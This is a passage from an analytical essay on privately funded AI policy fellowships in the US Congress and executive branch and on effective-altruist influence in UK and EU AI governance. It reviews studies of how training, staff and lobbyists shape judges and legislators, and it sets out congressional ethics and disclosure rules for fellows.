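In October 2023, between those last two steps, Politico claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Politico did not name or count the researchers in that sentence. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because effective altruists had paid for much of the early research on AI risk. A government that hired experienced AI safety researchers would almost inevitably hire some whom the movement had funded. Their number would be evidence of favouritism only if the taskforce had passed over equally qualified people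 from elsewhere.

The claim's use of "regulate" is also a problem, because the institute that grew out of the taskforce could test models and publish research but could not make a company do anything. At most, people linked to the movement dominated the British government's technical work on AI safety and perhaps the agenda of its summit at Bletchley in November 2023. Every participating jurisdiction signed a declaration about serious misuse and loss of control, which the movement had long worried about. But the declaration also mentioned disinformation and called for "human-centric" AI, and its signatories had no obligation to a British taskforce.

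Politico's claim is therefore plausible for one part of British policy but too strong for regulation as a whole. To reach a firmer conclusion, someone would have to list the taskforce's staff and their previous funders, then find out who proposed the main decisions.

Britain had more influence abroad because other governments copied it. The United States and Japan set up similar institutes, and Singapore gave an existing body a comparable role. But governments that copy Britain may not keep its original priorities. France, for example, renamed the next summit in the series the AI Action Summit and gave innovation much more attention.

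### Placements in Brussels

A job in the European Union's AI Office could give someone more power than one in the British institute, because the office regulates the EU's AI market under the AI Act. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and works on the codes of practice that companies follow. Araujo and colleagues date its launch to early 2024, about three years after the EU began designing such a body.

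Talos Network is an organised pipeline into this system. In a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, it offers mid-career professionals contacts across EU institutions and industry, and pays their expenses for a policymaking summit in Brussels. The listing is evidence only of an attempt to place people, because it does not name the organisations that take participants or state whether earlier participants worked on the AI Act.

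Timing also limits what new participants could change, because the current call closes in December 2026, long after the EU adopted the Act. Participants could still affect how officials apply it, for instance by helping to decide what a company must test before releasing a model, which can matter a great deal to the company.

### Civil rights scholars and technology investors

Other networks besides Matheny's had people in Biden's White House. In October 2022 the science office, where Matheny had worked until that summer, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the work, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, helped write it. The *Blueprint* set out non-binding principles such as protection against discrimination by algorithms, privacy, and the right to an explanation.

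Venkatasubramanian later criticised Open Philanthropy for following Eric Schmidt's "playbook" of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". Scholars with quite different worries about AI, including Venkatasubramanian himself, also saw the value of working inside government. Open Philanthropy had the advantage of being able to fund think tanks, training and fellowships year after year, so new people kept arriving after the first ones left.

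Biden cited the *Blueprint* in his 2023 executive order, which dealt with both discrimination and national security. Civil rights scholars and safety researchers could therefore each find some of their ideas in the order, which was later revoked.

In 2025 Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and put Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale AI, in charge of the science office. Trump chose both men himself, so neither needed a fellowship to enter government. That July they both signed the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI.

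However, the plan also recommended that government test advanced models for national security risks and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, both of which Matheny's network had wanted. Sacks and Kratsios had come to government by another route and had little reason to favour that network, so both ideas evidently appealed to people outside it. This makes it more likely that another group of advisers in 2022 and 2023 would have recommended something similar, though perhaps later or with different details.

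## What studies of staff, lobbyists and judges show about influence

No controlled study appears to have tested whether AI policy fellows change policy. Linos and colleagues compared fellows with finalists, but only to see where they worked afterwards. Nobody can observe what Biden's October 2023 executive order would have contained without RAND. The best evidence therefore comes from judges, congressional staff and lobbyists, who are in roughly similar positions and are easier to study because there are thousands of them and their circumstances change at different times. How well the findings apply to AI policy fellows depends on how similar their positions are.

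### An economics course for federal judges

In 1976 Henry Manne added a course for federal judges to his seminars on the economic study of law. The course lasted two weeks and ran once or twice a year until 1998. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money, which paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel, where they could bring their families. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed judges' decisions.

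The organisers invited liberal as well as conservative economists to teach on the course, and both Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman did so. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberals got safer topics, such as supply and demand.

Ash and colleagues collected about 200,000 decisions that the circuit courts published between 1970 and 2005. These are the appeals courts just below the Supreme Court, and their judges usually decide cases in panels of three. The researchers also used about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, where a single judge decides the sentence. They measured economic language with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its wording was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs".

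In the years just after the course, circuit judges used more economic language, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also voted more often against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. This increase was 16 to 17 percentage points in the main results, but the researchers elsewhere describe it as 15 percent. For a judge who had voted against the agencies 40% of the time, a 15 percent increase would be only six percentage points.

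District judges who had taken the course became about six percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was eight points for non-drug crimes and four points for drug crimes, though the latter was too small to distinguish from chance. Friedman and some other instructors wanted to legalise drugs, so this pattern suggests that judges responded to what the course taught rather than simply becoming stricter in general.

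### Why compare a judge with the same judge

Comparing judges who took the course with judges who never did would not reliably show its effect. Ash and colleagues found that the two groups had differed before the course, both in how they decided cases and in how their decisions were changing. Republican appointees and older judges were slightly more likely to go, and judges who already distrusted regulators may have found two weeks of economics more appealing.

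They therefore used difference-in-differences, as Linos and colleagues did for fellows and finalists. Comparing each judge's decisions before and after the course removes the effect of the judge's fixed traits, but not the effect of changes that affected all judges. Federal courts became more conservative after the mid-1970s, so an average judge would have looked more conservative after the course even if the lectures had no effect.

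To correct for that, the researchers took each judge's change and subtracted the change among colleagues on the same court who took the course in a different year. In an invented example, Judge A attends in 1980 and goes from voting against agencies in 30% of cases to 50%. Judge B, a colleague who does not attend until 1986, goes from 30% to 35% over the same period. The estimated effect on Judge A is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

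In simplified form, their equation is:

vote = judge + court in that year + γ × attended + error

"Judge" stands for a judge's usual voting rate, and "court in that year" for whatever affected all the judges on a court that year. "Attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, so γ (gamma) is the effect of the course. The courts assign cases more or less at random. Otherwise, a judge newly interested in economics might have taken on different cases.

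The timing of judges' attendance could still bias the result. If Judge A signed up in 1980 because she was already losing patience with regulators, the estimated effect of the course would include a change that had begun before she attended. This is less likely because, for about the first decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so some had to wait for a later session. The party of the appointing president did not predict when a judge attended, although age did.

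However, judges' votes on labour and environmental agencies were already changing in the three years before they took the course. When the researchers allowed each judge a separate trend over time, this early change disappeared and the jump after the course remained. They still could not rule out that some judges had attended because their views were shifting. The agency result disappeared when they counted every case equally instead of giving each judge equal weight in each year.

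The results for economic language and prison sentences do not show the same early movement. However, the language effect faded over time, and it disappeared when the comparison included judges who had never taken the course. Those judges may have been picking up economics elsewhere. Because Judge B eventually takes the course too, the method can measure the effect for only about six years.

Ash and colleagues compared the course with other kinds of persuasion, using a cautious estimate that it raised the conservative share of votes in labour and regulation cases by five percentage points. Before the course, the judges who attended had cast 46% of their votes in these cases conservatively, so 54 votes in every hundred could still change. Changing five of those 54 gives a persuasion rate of about 9%. Other researchers have estimated a rate of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting.

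The researchers also suggested that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative judging between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiplied the estimated five-point effect by the 40% of circuit judges who attended, which gave two points of a total rise of about 20. The five-point estimate is imprecise, so the tenth is mainly illustrative.

In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who worked with those who had attended the course also began to use more economic language. If training spread like this, a few well-placed people could change a whole institution. But the later version of the paper found little evidence that the course had affected attendees' colleagues.

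The course very probably changed how attending judges wrote, at least for a few years, and probably changed how they ruled. The lectures may not have been the only cause. The organisers kept in touch with the judges, sent them material and invited them to more events. Judges may also have met law professors who recommended like-minded clerks. A fellowship also combines training with contacts, so even a good study of one might not show which mattered.

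### House members who hire the same staff

Some congressional staff move from one member to another. Pete Rouse, for example, was chief of staff to Senator Tom Daschle and then to the newly elected Senator Barack Obama. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, used such moves to look for staff influence. If senior staff carry methods and opinions with them, two members who have employed the same person should resemble each other more than their party and district would predict.

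Montgomery and Nyhan had employment records for the personal offices of House members from 1993, and analysed the seven Congresses that sat between 1997 and 2011. They linked two members if a senior aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the two before it. Then they repeated the exercise with legislative assistants and other policy staff included. Their model can be written as:

member's score = ρ × average score of linked members + party, district and other factors + error

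The score measures either how successfully a member moves bills through Congress or how conservatively the member votes. For example, if ρ (rho) were 0.1, a member whose linked colleagues scored ten points higher would score one point higher. If staff made no difference and did not choose similar employers, ρ should be about zero.

Members who had shared a senior aide were more similar in effectiveness, but their votes were more similar only when Montgomery and Nyhan also counted policy staff. This makes sense because a chief of staff negotiates with other offices and party leaders, while a legislative assistant advises on hundreds of votes. An AI fellow's job is usually closer to the legislative assistant's, so the voting result is more relevant to fellows, though it is also harder to interpret.

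Staff may choose to work for members who already agree with one another. To check this, Montgomery and Nyhan looked at members who had shared junior employees with no policy duties. Such employees may also prefer like-minded employers, but they can hardly change how those employers vote. The researchers also looked at members who would later share a senior aide, since the aide could not be the reason for any resemblance that already existed. The researchers could use this second check only for effectiveness, because members' voting records barely change from one Congress to the next.

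Montgomery and Nyhan concluded that staff carry expertise between offices and help form members' positions. Their evidence is good enough to show that staff do more than carry out instructions. It does not show which member influenced the other, or whether the resemblance between them changed any law.

Moves between offices were also rare. Only 12% of senior and policy staff held such jobs under more than one member, and fewer than 50 of almost 13,000 worked for both parties. The study left out committee staff, although committees host many AI fellows. The voting result has not held in state legislatures. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike, and by some measures they voted less alike.

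*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites Joshua McCrain's finding that House members with more experienced staff tend to be more effective. This may be partly because effective members find it easier to attract experienced staff.

Staff cuts could provide a better test, but they usually affect every office at once. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes an exception from 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations, which were groups of members with their own staff. The members who had led these groups lost help that other members had never had, and the researcher concluded that losing staff can make a member less effective.

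If losing staff makes members less effective, an outside-funded fellow probably makes them more effective, whatever the fellow believes. The funder's choice of which offices to help could then matter more than the fellow's opinions.

### What a senator is worth to a former aide

Former congressional staff can earn a living as lobbyists from what they learned and whom they met. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy, while critics say that clients pay for their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at what happens to former aides turned lobbyists when the senator they worked for leaves office. They still know as much about tax law or drug patents, but they have lost their connection to a sitting senator.

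Blanes i Vidal and colleagues matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked in Congress. Like Ash and colleagues, they compared people with themselves, tracking each lobbyist's revenue in six-month periods before and after the member of Congress they had worked for left office. They also subtracted the change in revenue among former aides to other politicians of the same party and chamber, because a whole party can gain or lose power at an election.

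When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. For a typical former aide, whose contracts brought in about $760,000 a year, this was a loss of $182,000. The drop came within six months, with no sign of a decline beforehand, and three years later revenue was still about 20% lower. When a House member left, the revenue of their former aides showed no clear change on average, probably because a single senator has more power than a single representative.

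Revenue fell most when the senator had sat on one of the most powerful committees. The drop was 36% for the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending. When the senator had sat on neither, the drop was too small to detect. This pattern is hard to explain if clients were paying only for expertise.

But the result covers only 88 lobbyists who lost a senator. The researchers also credited each lobbyist with the full value of any contract that named them, so $182,000 is not the drop in a lobbyist's own pay. More importantly, they measured what clients paid, not what clients got. A client can pay for a meeting that changes nothing, though companies presumably expect something for their money. The study is strong evidence that contacts are valuable, but only indirect evidence that they change policy.

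The finding is a problem for a fellowship that wants its alumni to stay in government. A year in a powerful senator's office gives a fellow a contact that lobbying firms will pay for, although probably a weaker one than a long-serving aide would have. The contact loses much of its value when the senator leaves office, which gives the fellow a reason to move to a lobbying firm early. Contacts that alumni use to argue for AI safety lose value in the same way, so a network with contacts in only a few offices can lose much of its access in one election.

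### What senior staff believe about their constituents

A fellow's advice usually has to go through a chief of staff or legislative director before it reaches the member. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed people in these two jobs in August 2016 (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). They asked what share of the member's constituents would support each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates of state or district opinion based on large public surveys.

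The guesses were poor. 91% of the staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated constituents' support for repealing Barack Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican overestimated it. Staff who disagreed with their constituents guessed less accurately, as did those who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups.

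That contact might not have caused the errors, since staff who already have a distorted picture of their district may choose to talk to such groups. So Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues added two experiments. In one, staff judged letters from businesses more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people.

The other was a list experiment, which lets people admit to something embarrassing without saying so directly. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list plus the embarrassing one. Each person reports only how many are true. With invented averages of 1.50 and 1.95, about 45% of those who saw the longer list must have counted the extra statement. By this method, about 45% of senior staff had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution.

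Only 101 people answered the survey, 9.6% of those invited, and Democrats were somewhat overrepresented. If the researchers divided them evenly, each group in the list experiment had about 50 people, so the true share could be well above or below 45%. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also say they did not measure the effect of staff on policy. A member can ignore the advice of a chief of staff who misjudges the district.

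The survey does support the idea that experienced staff can be influenced by the people who contact them. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, found that congressional offices also ask outside groups for their opinions, as well as responding to the public. On AI, the fellow may well decide whom to call, and could then narrow the range of experts a member hears from without recommending anything.

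### How much carries over to AI fellows

Fellows have much less power than judges. A district judge can send someone to prison without a colleague's agreement, and a circuit judge needs only one other vote to decide a case. A fellow has no vote and works for people who can reject the advice. Even if a two-week course changed a judge's votes by 16 points, a fellow might change a senator's votes by much less.

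Law clerks are a closer parallel. They are typically young lawyers who work for a judge for a year or so and often help write opinions. Ash and colleagues cite research on the Supreme Court by Bonica and colleagues (2019), who found that a change in the ideology of a justice's clerks sometimes shifts the justice's votes. This suggests that junior, temporary and supervised assistants can sometimes influence even a very experienced decision-maker. However, a justice whose views are already changing may start to hire different clerks, so the clerks may not be the cause of the shift.

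A justice is also a better lawyer than the clerk and can spot a bad argument. Few congressional offices have anyone who can check an AI fellow's work in this way. *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, describes them as overworked and short of policy experience because so many leave. On a technical question, such as how powerful a chip must be before export rules apply, the fellow's answer may go into a draft bill unchecked. Outsiders can still challenge the draft once it leaves the office, as Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association did with Senator Banks's chip bill.

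Learning about research can also change elected officials' decisions. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment in Brazil by Hjort and colleagues (2021), who chose at random which mayors to tell about research on policies. The mayors who were told changed their beliefs and then their policies. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than any of the studies of Congress. But mayors can often act on new information directly, without needing the majority that a member of Congress does.

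TechCongress could also assign fellows to offices by lottery, though it would have to stop letting fellows and offices choose each other. Offices made seven offers for each fellow in 2020, so there are many offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one to serve as a comparison. Suppose that 20% of offices would introduce an AI bill in a given year without a fellow. With 15 offices in each group, fellows would have to raise that share by about 29 points, to almost half, before a researcher could confidently rule out chance. With 150 in each group, an increase of about nine points would be enough, but TechCongress would need a decade at its present size to place that many fellows.

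Manne's course for judges also differed from Horizon's and TechCongress's programmes because it trained people who already had power and left them in their jobs, as the Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship does. The best study of a privately funded programme is therefore more direct evidence for the influence of training existing officials than of placing new ones.

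It also makes a programme's neutrality harder to judge. Manne's curriculum was mainstream economics, and many Democratic appointees praised it, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, yet the decisions of judges who attended became more conservative. Horizon can honestly say that it takes no policy positions and still affect policy through the subjects it teaches and the people it introduces to fellows.

But donors may not get the effect they wanted. Manne raised money for the course by writing to eleven large corporations, mainly about antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks. In a 2022 abstract, Ash and colleagues reported that the judges had become more lenient in antitrust cases, but in the later version they had only about 100 such cases and mostly found no clear effect. The clearer change was in votes against labour and environmental agencies,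 which the corporations may have welcomed just as much.

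## Conflict of interest, disclosure and the alternatives

Sponsors pay the salary of an outside-funded fellow, whereas the corporations that paid for Manne's course did not pay the judges' salaries. Critics object that a public office with such a fellow takes advice from someone paid by a body with an interest in the outcome. This objection does not depend on whether fellows change policy, because a conflict of interest exists even if the advice is good or the senator ignores it.

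Tim Stretton worked on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He said of Horizon, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress".

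David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for years, was more worried about concealment. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Full disclosure would address most of Skaggs's complaint, but not Stretton's.

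Zwetsloot denied that Horizon pursued policy goals or directed fellows to particular offices. He said it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from the foundation. Two years later, Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money.

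The host offices mostly said they were in charge. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that senior staff always supervised his fellow and that the senator decided policy. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers before industry, but would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions, and had since joined the permanent staff.

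Supervision reasonably addresses the fear that a sponsor is giving orders, but it works less well on technical questions, where a senator can make every decision and still depend on the fellow for the list of options.

### Four kinds of interest

Stretton uses the phrase "the AI industry" as if a foundation's money were a company's. Critics of the fellowships often don't distinguish between financial gain, policy goals, loyalty to a movement and the hope of a later job, though a rule against one of these interests may do nothing about the others.

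Financial gain is the simplest conflict of interest. If a chip maker pays a fellow who works on export rules, the company could earn more because of that fellow's advice. But the office might have a financial interest even without the fellow. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* counted at least 106 members of Congress whose households held AI investments in September 2026, worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in total. At least 44 of them sat on committees that deal with subjects such as AI safety and chips. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, reported household holdings of $8.5 million to $38 million. No law prevents members from owning shares in companies they oversee.

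A donor can also want a law without making money from it. Skaggs's comparison with AIPAC is about such policy goals, and it fits Open Philanthropy better than Stretton's accusation does, because the foundation openly wanted government to reduce catastrophic risk.

Loyalty to a movement is harder to regulate. In its 2022 selection document, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its interest in catastrophic risk, and fellows who do may favour the same ideas as their friends and mentors. But a permanent staffer on a public salary could have the same friends. Many people in Congress have strong loyalties to parties, churches and causes, and an ethics office could hardly require them all to declare their beliefs.

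A fellow who hopes to join OpenAI, or a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, has a reason not to annoy a future employer. Permanent staff have the same incentive, as the market for former Senate aides shows, but it is probably stronger for fellows because they know their job will end within a year or two.

### Moskovitz, OpenAI and Anthropic

The financial accusation depends mainly on Dustin Moskovitz's links to two AI companies, which Politico described in October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares. In 2016, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

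These links could create goodwill between Moskovitz and Altman, but they would not make Moskovitz richer if Congress favoured OpenAI. The Asana deal gave Altman's side a stake in Moskovitz's company, rather than the reverse.

The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

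Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged that any returns on his investment would go to his philanthropic work. That answers the charge that he wanted to enrich himself, but his philanthropy still has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, because he has more to give away, including to fellowships, if the company's value rises.

Critics thought licensing AI developers would serve that interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller competitors that build less dangerous systems. Both could be right about different companies, because a start-up with a small model would escape the rules, while one trying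 to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for a licence out of a much smaller budget.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz's investment was in Anthropic, so the theory that fellows promoted licensing to make him money fits the facts poorly.

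Politico's list describes the position in 2023, and one person on it, Jason Matheny, has since left the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. For a fellow who starts work now, the most relevant fact is the size of any stake in Anthropic that Moskovitz or his foundations still hold, which matters more than which people once shared a flat.

### The Personnel Act does not name Congress

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", and the Washington Examiner later repeated the claim. The claim is right about the federal government, but the part about Capitol Hill does not match the text of the law in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*.

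The Act covers assignments to a "federal agency", which it defines as including executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the now-closed Office of Technology Assessment. The definition does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the legislative bodies already listed. Fellows in Congress instead depend on exceptions in the two chambers' ethics rules.

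The Act allows assignments to a federal agency of up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. Universities can lend staff, as can federally funded research centres and, since 1978, nonprofits whose main functions include providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments. Ordinary technology companies do not qualify, so Nvidia could not use the Act to lend an engineer to the Commerce Department.

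Under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the agency that wants the help does most of the checking. It certifies that the nonprofit qualifies after reviewing documents such as its bylaws and proof of its tax status. The fellow must already have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position, so a programme cannot hire an expert and immediately lend them to an agency. The agency, the nonprofit and the fellow then sign a written agreement.

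### The exception for education

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money for official work. According to a 1990 letter from the House Ethics Committee, the commission that proposed the ban thought no company or other outside party should pay for the House's official business, and wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. An ethics committee extended the ban to donated services but exempted fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests.

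Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), an office may choose its fellow but may not raise money for the programme. The office should not give the fellow duties that bring the sponsor any "direct or indirect benefit", apart from adding to the fellow's own knowledge. In the manual's example, the Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while a pharmaceutical company pays her, if she does not work on legislation that will "directly benefit" the company. The example is looser than the rule because it leaves out indirect benefits, so a chip company's fellow who worked on permits for data centres might meet the example's condition but still break the rule.

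Fellows are not House employees, so the House cannot technically enforce its rules against them. The committee therefore recommends that offices get a promise of good conduct from fellows. It can act against members, and in the 1990s it found that Newt Gingrich had broken the ban by having a volunteer routinely present in his office. In another case it objected to a member's "informal advisor" because the adviser was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. A sponsor with a recognised programme therefore gives an office some legal protection.

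The Senate has a similar ban and exception, and the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational. The main text of the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interests. Its answers to common questions apply the restriction more broadly, whenever an outside entity funds the programme.

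The difference matters a lot for AI fellows. The narrower version would probably not restrict TechCongress fellows, because TechCongress has no dominant funder and refuses company money. Horizon's first class is a harder case because its money came from Open Philanthropy, which was financed mainly by one couple. The couple's share of Horizon's known grants later fell below half, although some of the rest came through funds that do not name their donors.

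Under the broader version, a fellow from a programme that exists to improve AI policy could not work on AI policy. Senate offices evidently do not apply it that literally, since they have accepted AI specialists from several programmes for years.

The requirement that fellowships be mainly educational may be a bigger problem. Horizon advertises that its fellows "fill vital roles", and offices want them because they can do work that nobody else there can. Travis Moore of TechCongress told Roll Call that technical expertise "needs to live in-house". Stretton responded to this way of thinking in testimony to a House committee, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, saying that fellowships exist to further the fellows' education, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". The two aims are compatible, since a fellow can learn a lot by doing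 useful work, but the more a programme impresses its donors with what fellows get done, the less educational it looks.

### What the public can learn about a fellow

The Senate keeps the best public record of fellows paid by outside sources. Its rules require a report on anyone who works there for more than four weeks while receiving outside pay, unless they normally work less than eight hours a week. The form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), records the fellow's name, office, hours, pay, sponsor and dates. The supervisor must file it soon after the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves.

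Some fellows must also file a report on their own finances, which could reveal shares in an AI company. In 2025 the requirement applied to people who worked in the Senate for more than 60 days at an annual rate of at least $150,160. By that threshold, Horizon's senior fellows for 2027 would have to file, but its junior fellows would not. Mid-level fellows, who would receive $150,000 in salary and regular stipends, would fall $160 short.

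Many offices have not filed the basic form properly. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018, and about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's pay. POGO also compared the Senate's records with lists of former fellows and found that only 30% of the 230 AAAS fellows placed in the Senate between 2008 and 2018 had both the pay report and the signed agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The share was 50% for the most recent class. These figures are old, and compliance may have improved since.

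POGO's numbers are also inconsistent. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reports that 27% of the older forms listed no source of pay, but POGO's later publications give 16% for the same 2,014 forms. Either figure is high for a form whose main purpose is to name the payer.

Some AAAS fellows named AAAS as their payer on the form when a partner society was paying them. Even a correctly completed form has no space for the bills the fellow works on or the donors behind the sponsor. Fellows from an Asian Pacific American institute correctly named the institute, but not Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo or the other companies that sponsored its programme. Similarly, a Horizon fellow could correctly name Horizon without mentioning Moskovitz, which is close to Skaggs's complaint.

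The House, by contrast, kept no list of fellows and required no disclosure of their pay when Stretton testified during the pandemic. The 2022 manual says only that a sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. The regulations on the Personnel Act require federal agencies to keep each agreement but do not require them to publish it, and agencies must report to OPM only when OPM asks. A reporter can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Washington Examiner did for Ben Buchanan's move to the White House, but that law does not apply to Congress.

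POGO found that people had to read the Senate forms in person, so someone able to spend a day in Washington could probably find out who paid a given Senate fellow and how much. For a House fellow, they would have to rely on the programme's website or the fellow's own profile. Neither chamber's records would show what the fellow had worked on.

### Fellows from companies, universities and conservative groups

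Stretton's objection applies to many sponsors besides Horizon, and some of the clearest examples are outside AI. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee. The society had lobbied on a nuclear bill that senators added to a larger energy bill. The fellow wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on the energy bill and related amendments, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when the bill passed the Senate. POGO did not find out which sections he had worked on, but the public evidence of his role and his sponsor's lobbying is still more than anyone has published about a Horizon fellow.

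POGO reported that a former fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, which a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran at the time, wrote that a fellow could "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". A Sandia spokesman told POGO that its fellows never worked on issues that affected the labs. Microsoft and the other companies that part-funded AAAS's AI fellows had less control than Sandia because AAAS chose the fellows. But they had a more obvious financial stake in AI law than a foundation does.

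A university can also have interests. A fellow in Senator Harry Reid's office named the University of California's governing board as his payer, but he had come from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university managed. Georgetown has no weapons laboratory to protect, but a university that lends AI experts to government may also want government money for AI research.

The rules on outside pay largely don't apply to the Foundation for American Innovation's conservative programme, because the government already pays its participants. But the programme can still serve the foundation's policy goals. The same is true of trips on which officials meet AI companies. A rule about who pays salaries will therefore miss much of the outside influence.

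POGO itself placed two fellows with House committees, one under a Republican and one under a Democrat. It barred them from work that would benefit POGO and published their stipends. Finalists had to disclose their affiliations, and some had to sell assets or withdraw from certain work. POGO also limited its conversations with fellows to employment matters such as pay. AAAS, by contrast, requires progress reports, from which a sponsor learns what is happening inside the office. A programme that limits conversations as POGO did can't easily measure what its fellows achieve.

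### What Congress could do instead

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Stretton wanted the House to adopt the Senate's rules, both chambers to enforce them, and the forms to go online. He also wanted sponsors to reveal more and former fellows to wait a year before lobbying their old office. Only the waiting period addresses a fellow's later job, and it would not stop a fellow from taking a non-lobbying role at an AI company.

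People also find ways around disclosure rules. The House strengthened its rules for hearing witnesses in 2021, but *Think Tankers Are Skirting Congress's New Conflict of Interest Rules* (The New Republic, 2021) found that many witnesses from think tanks said they were representing themselves, so they did not have to report their employers' foreign or federal funding. Fellowship programmes could similarly avoid disclosing their original donors by naming only the last organisation to handle the money. A better disclosure form would require programmes to name every donor above a certain share of their budget, including donors who give through another fund.

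**Barring fellows from their funder's subjects** would cost no money but could remove the reason for having them. An office that wants help with AI has little use for an AI expert who can't work on it. A narrower ban could cover only bills on which the sponsor or a major donor has lobbied. This ban would be fairly easy to check against lobbying filings, and it would have applied to the nuclear fellow. But it would not cover fellows funded by a foundation that never lobbies but gives grants to groups that do.

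**Pooled funding** reduces a programme's dependence on any one donor, but it makes fundraising slower. TechCongress's 20% limit means it needs at least five funders and could keep running if any one of them withdrew. Having many donors helps less when they all want the same thing, as five technology companies might on copyright.

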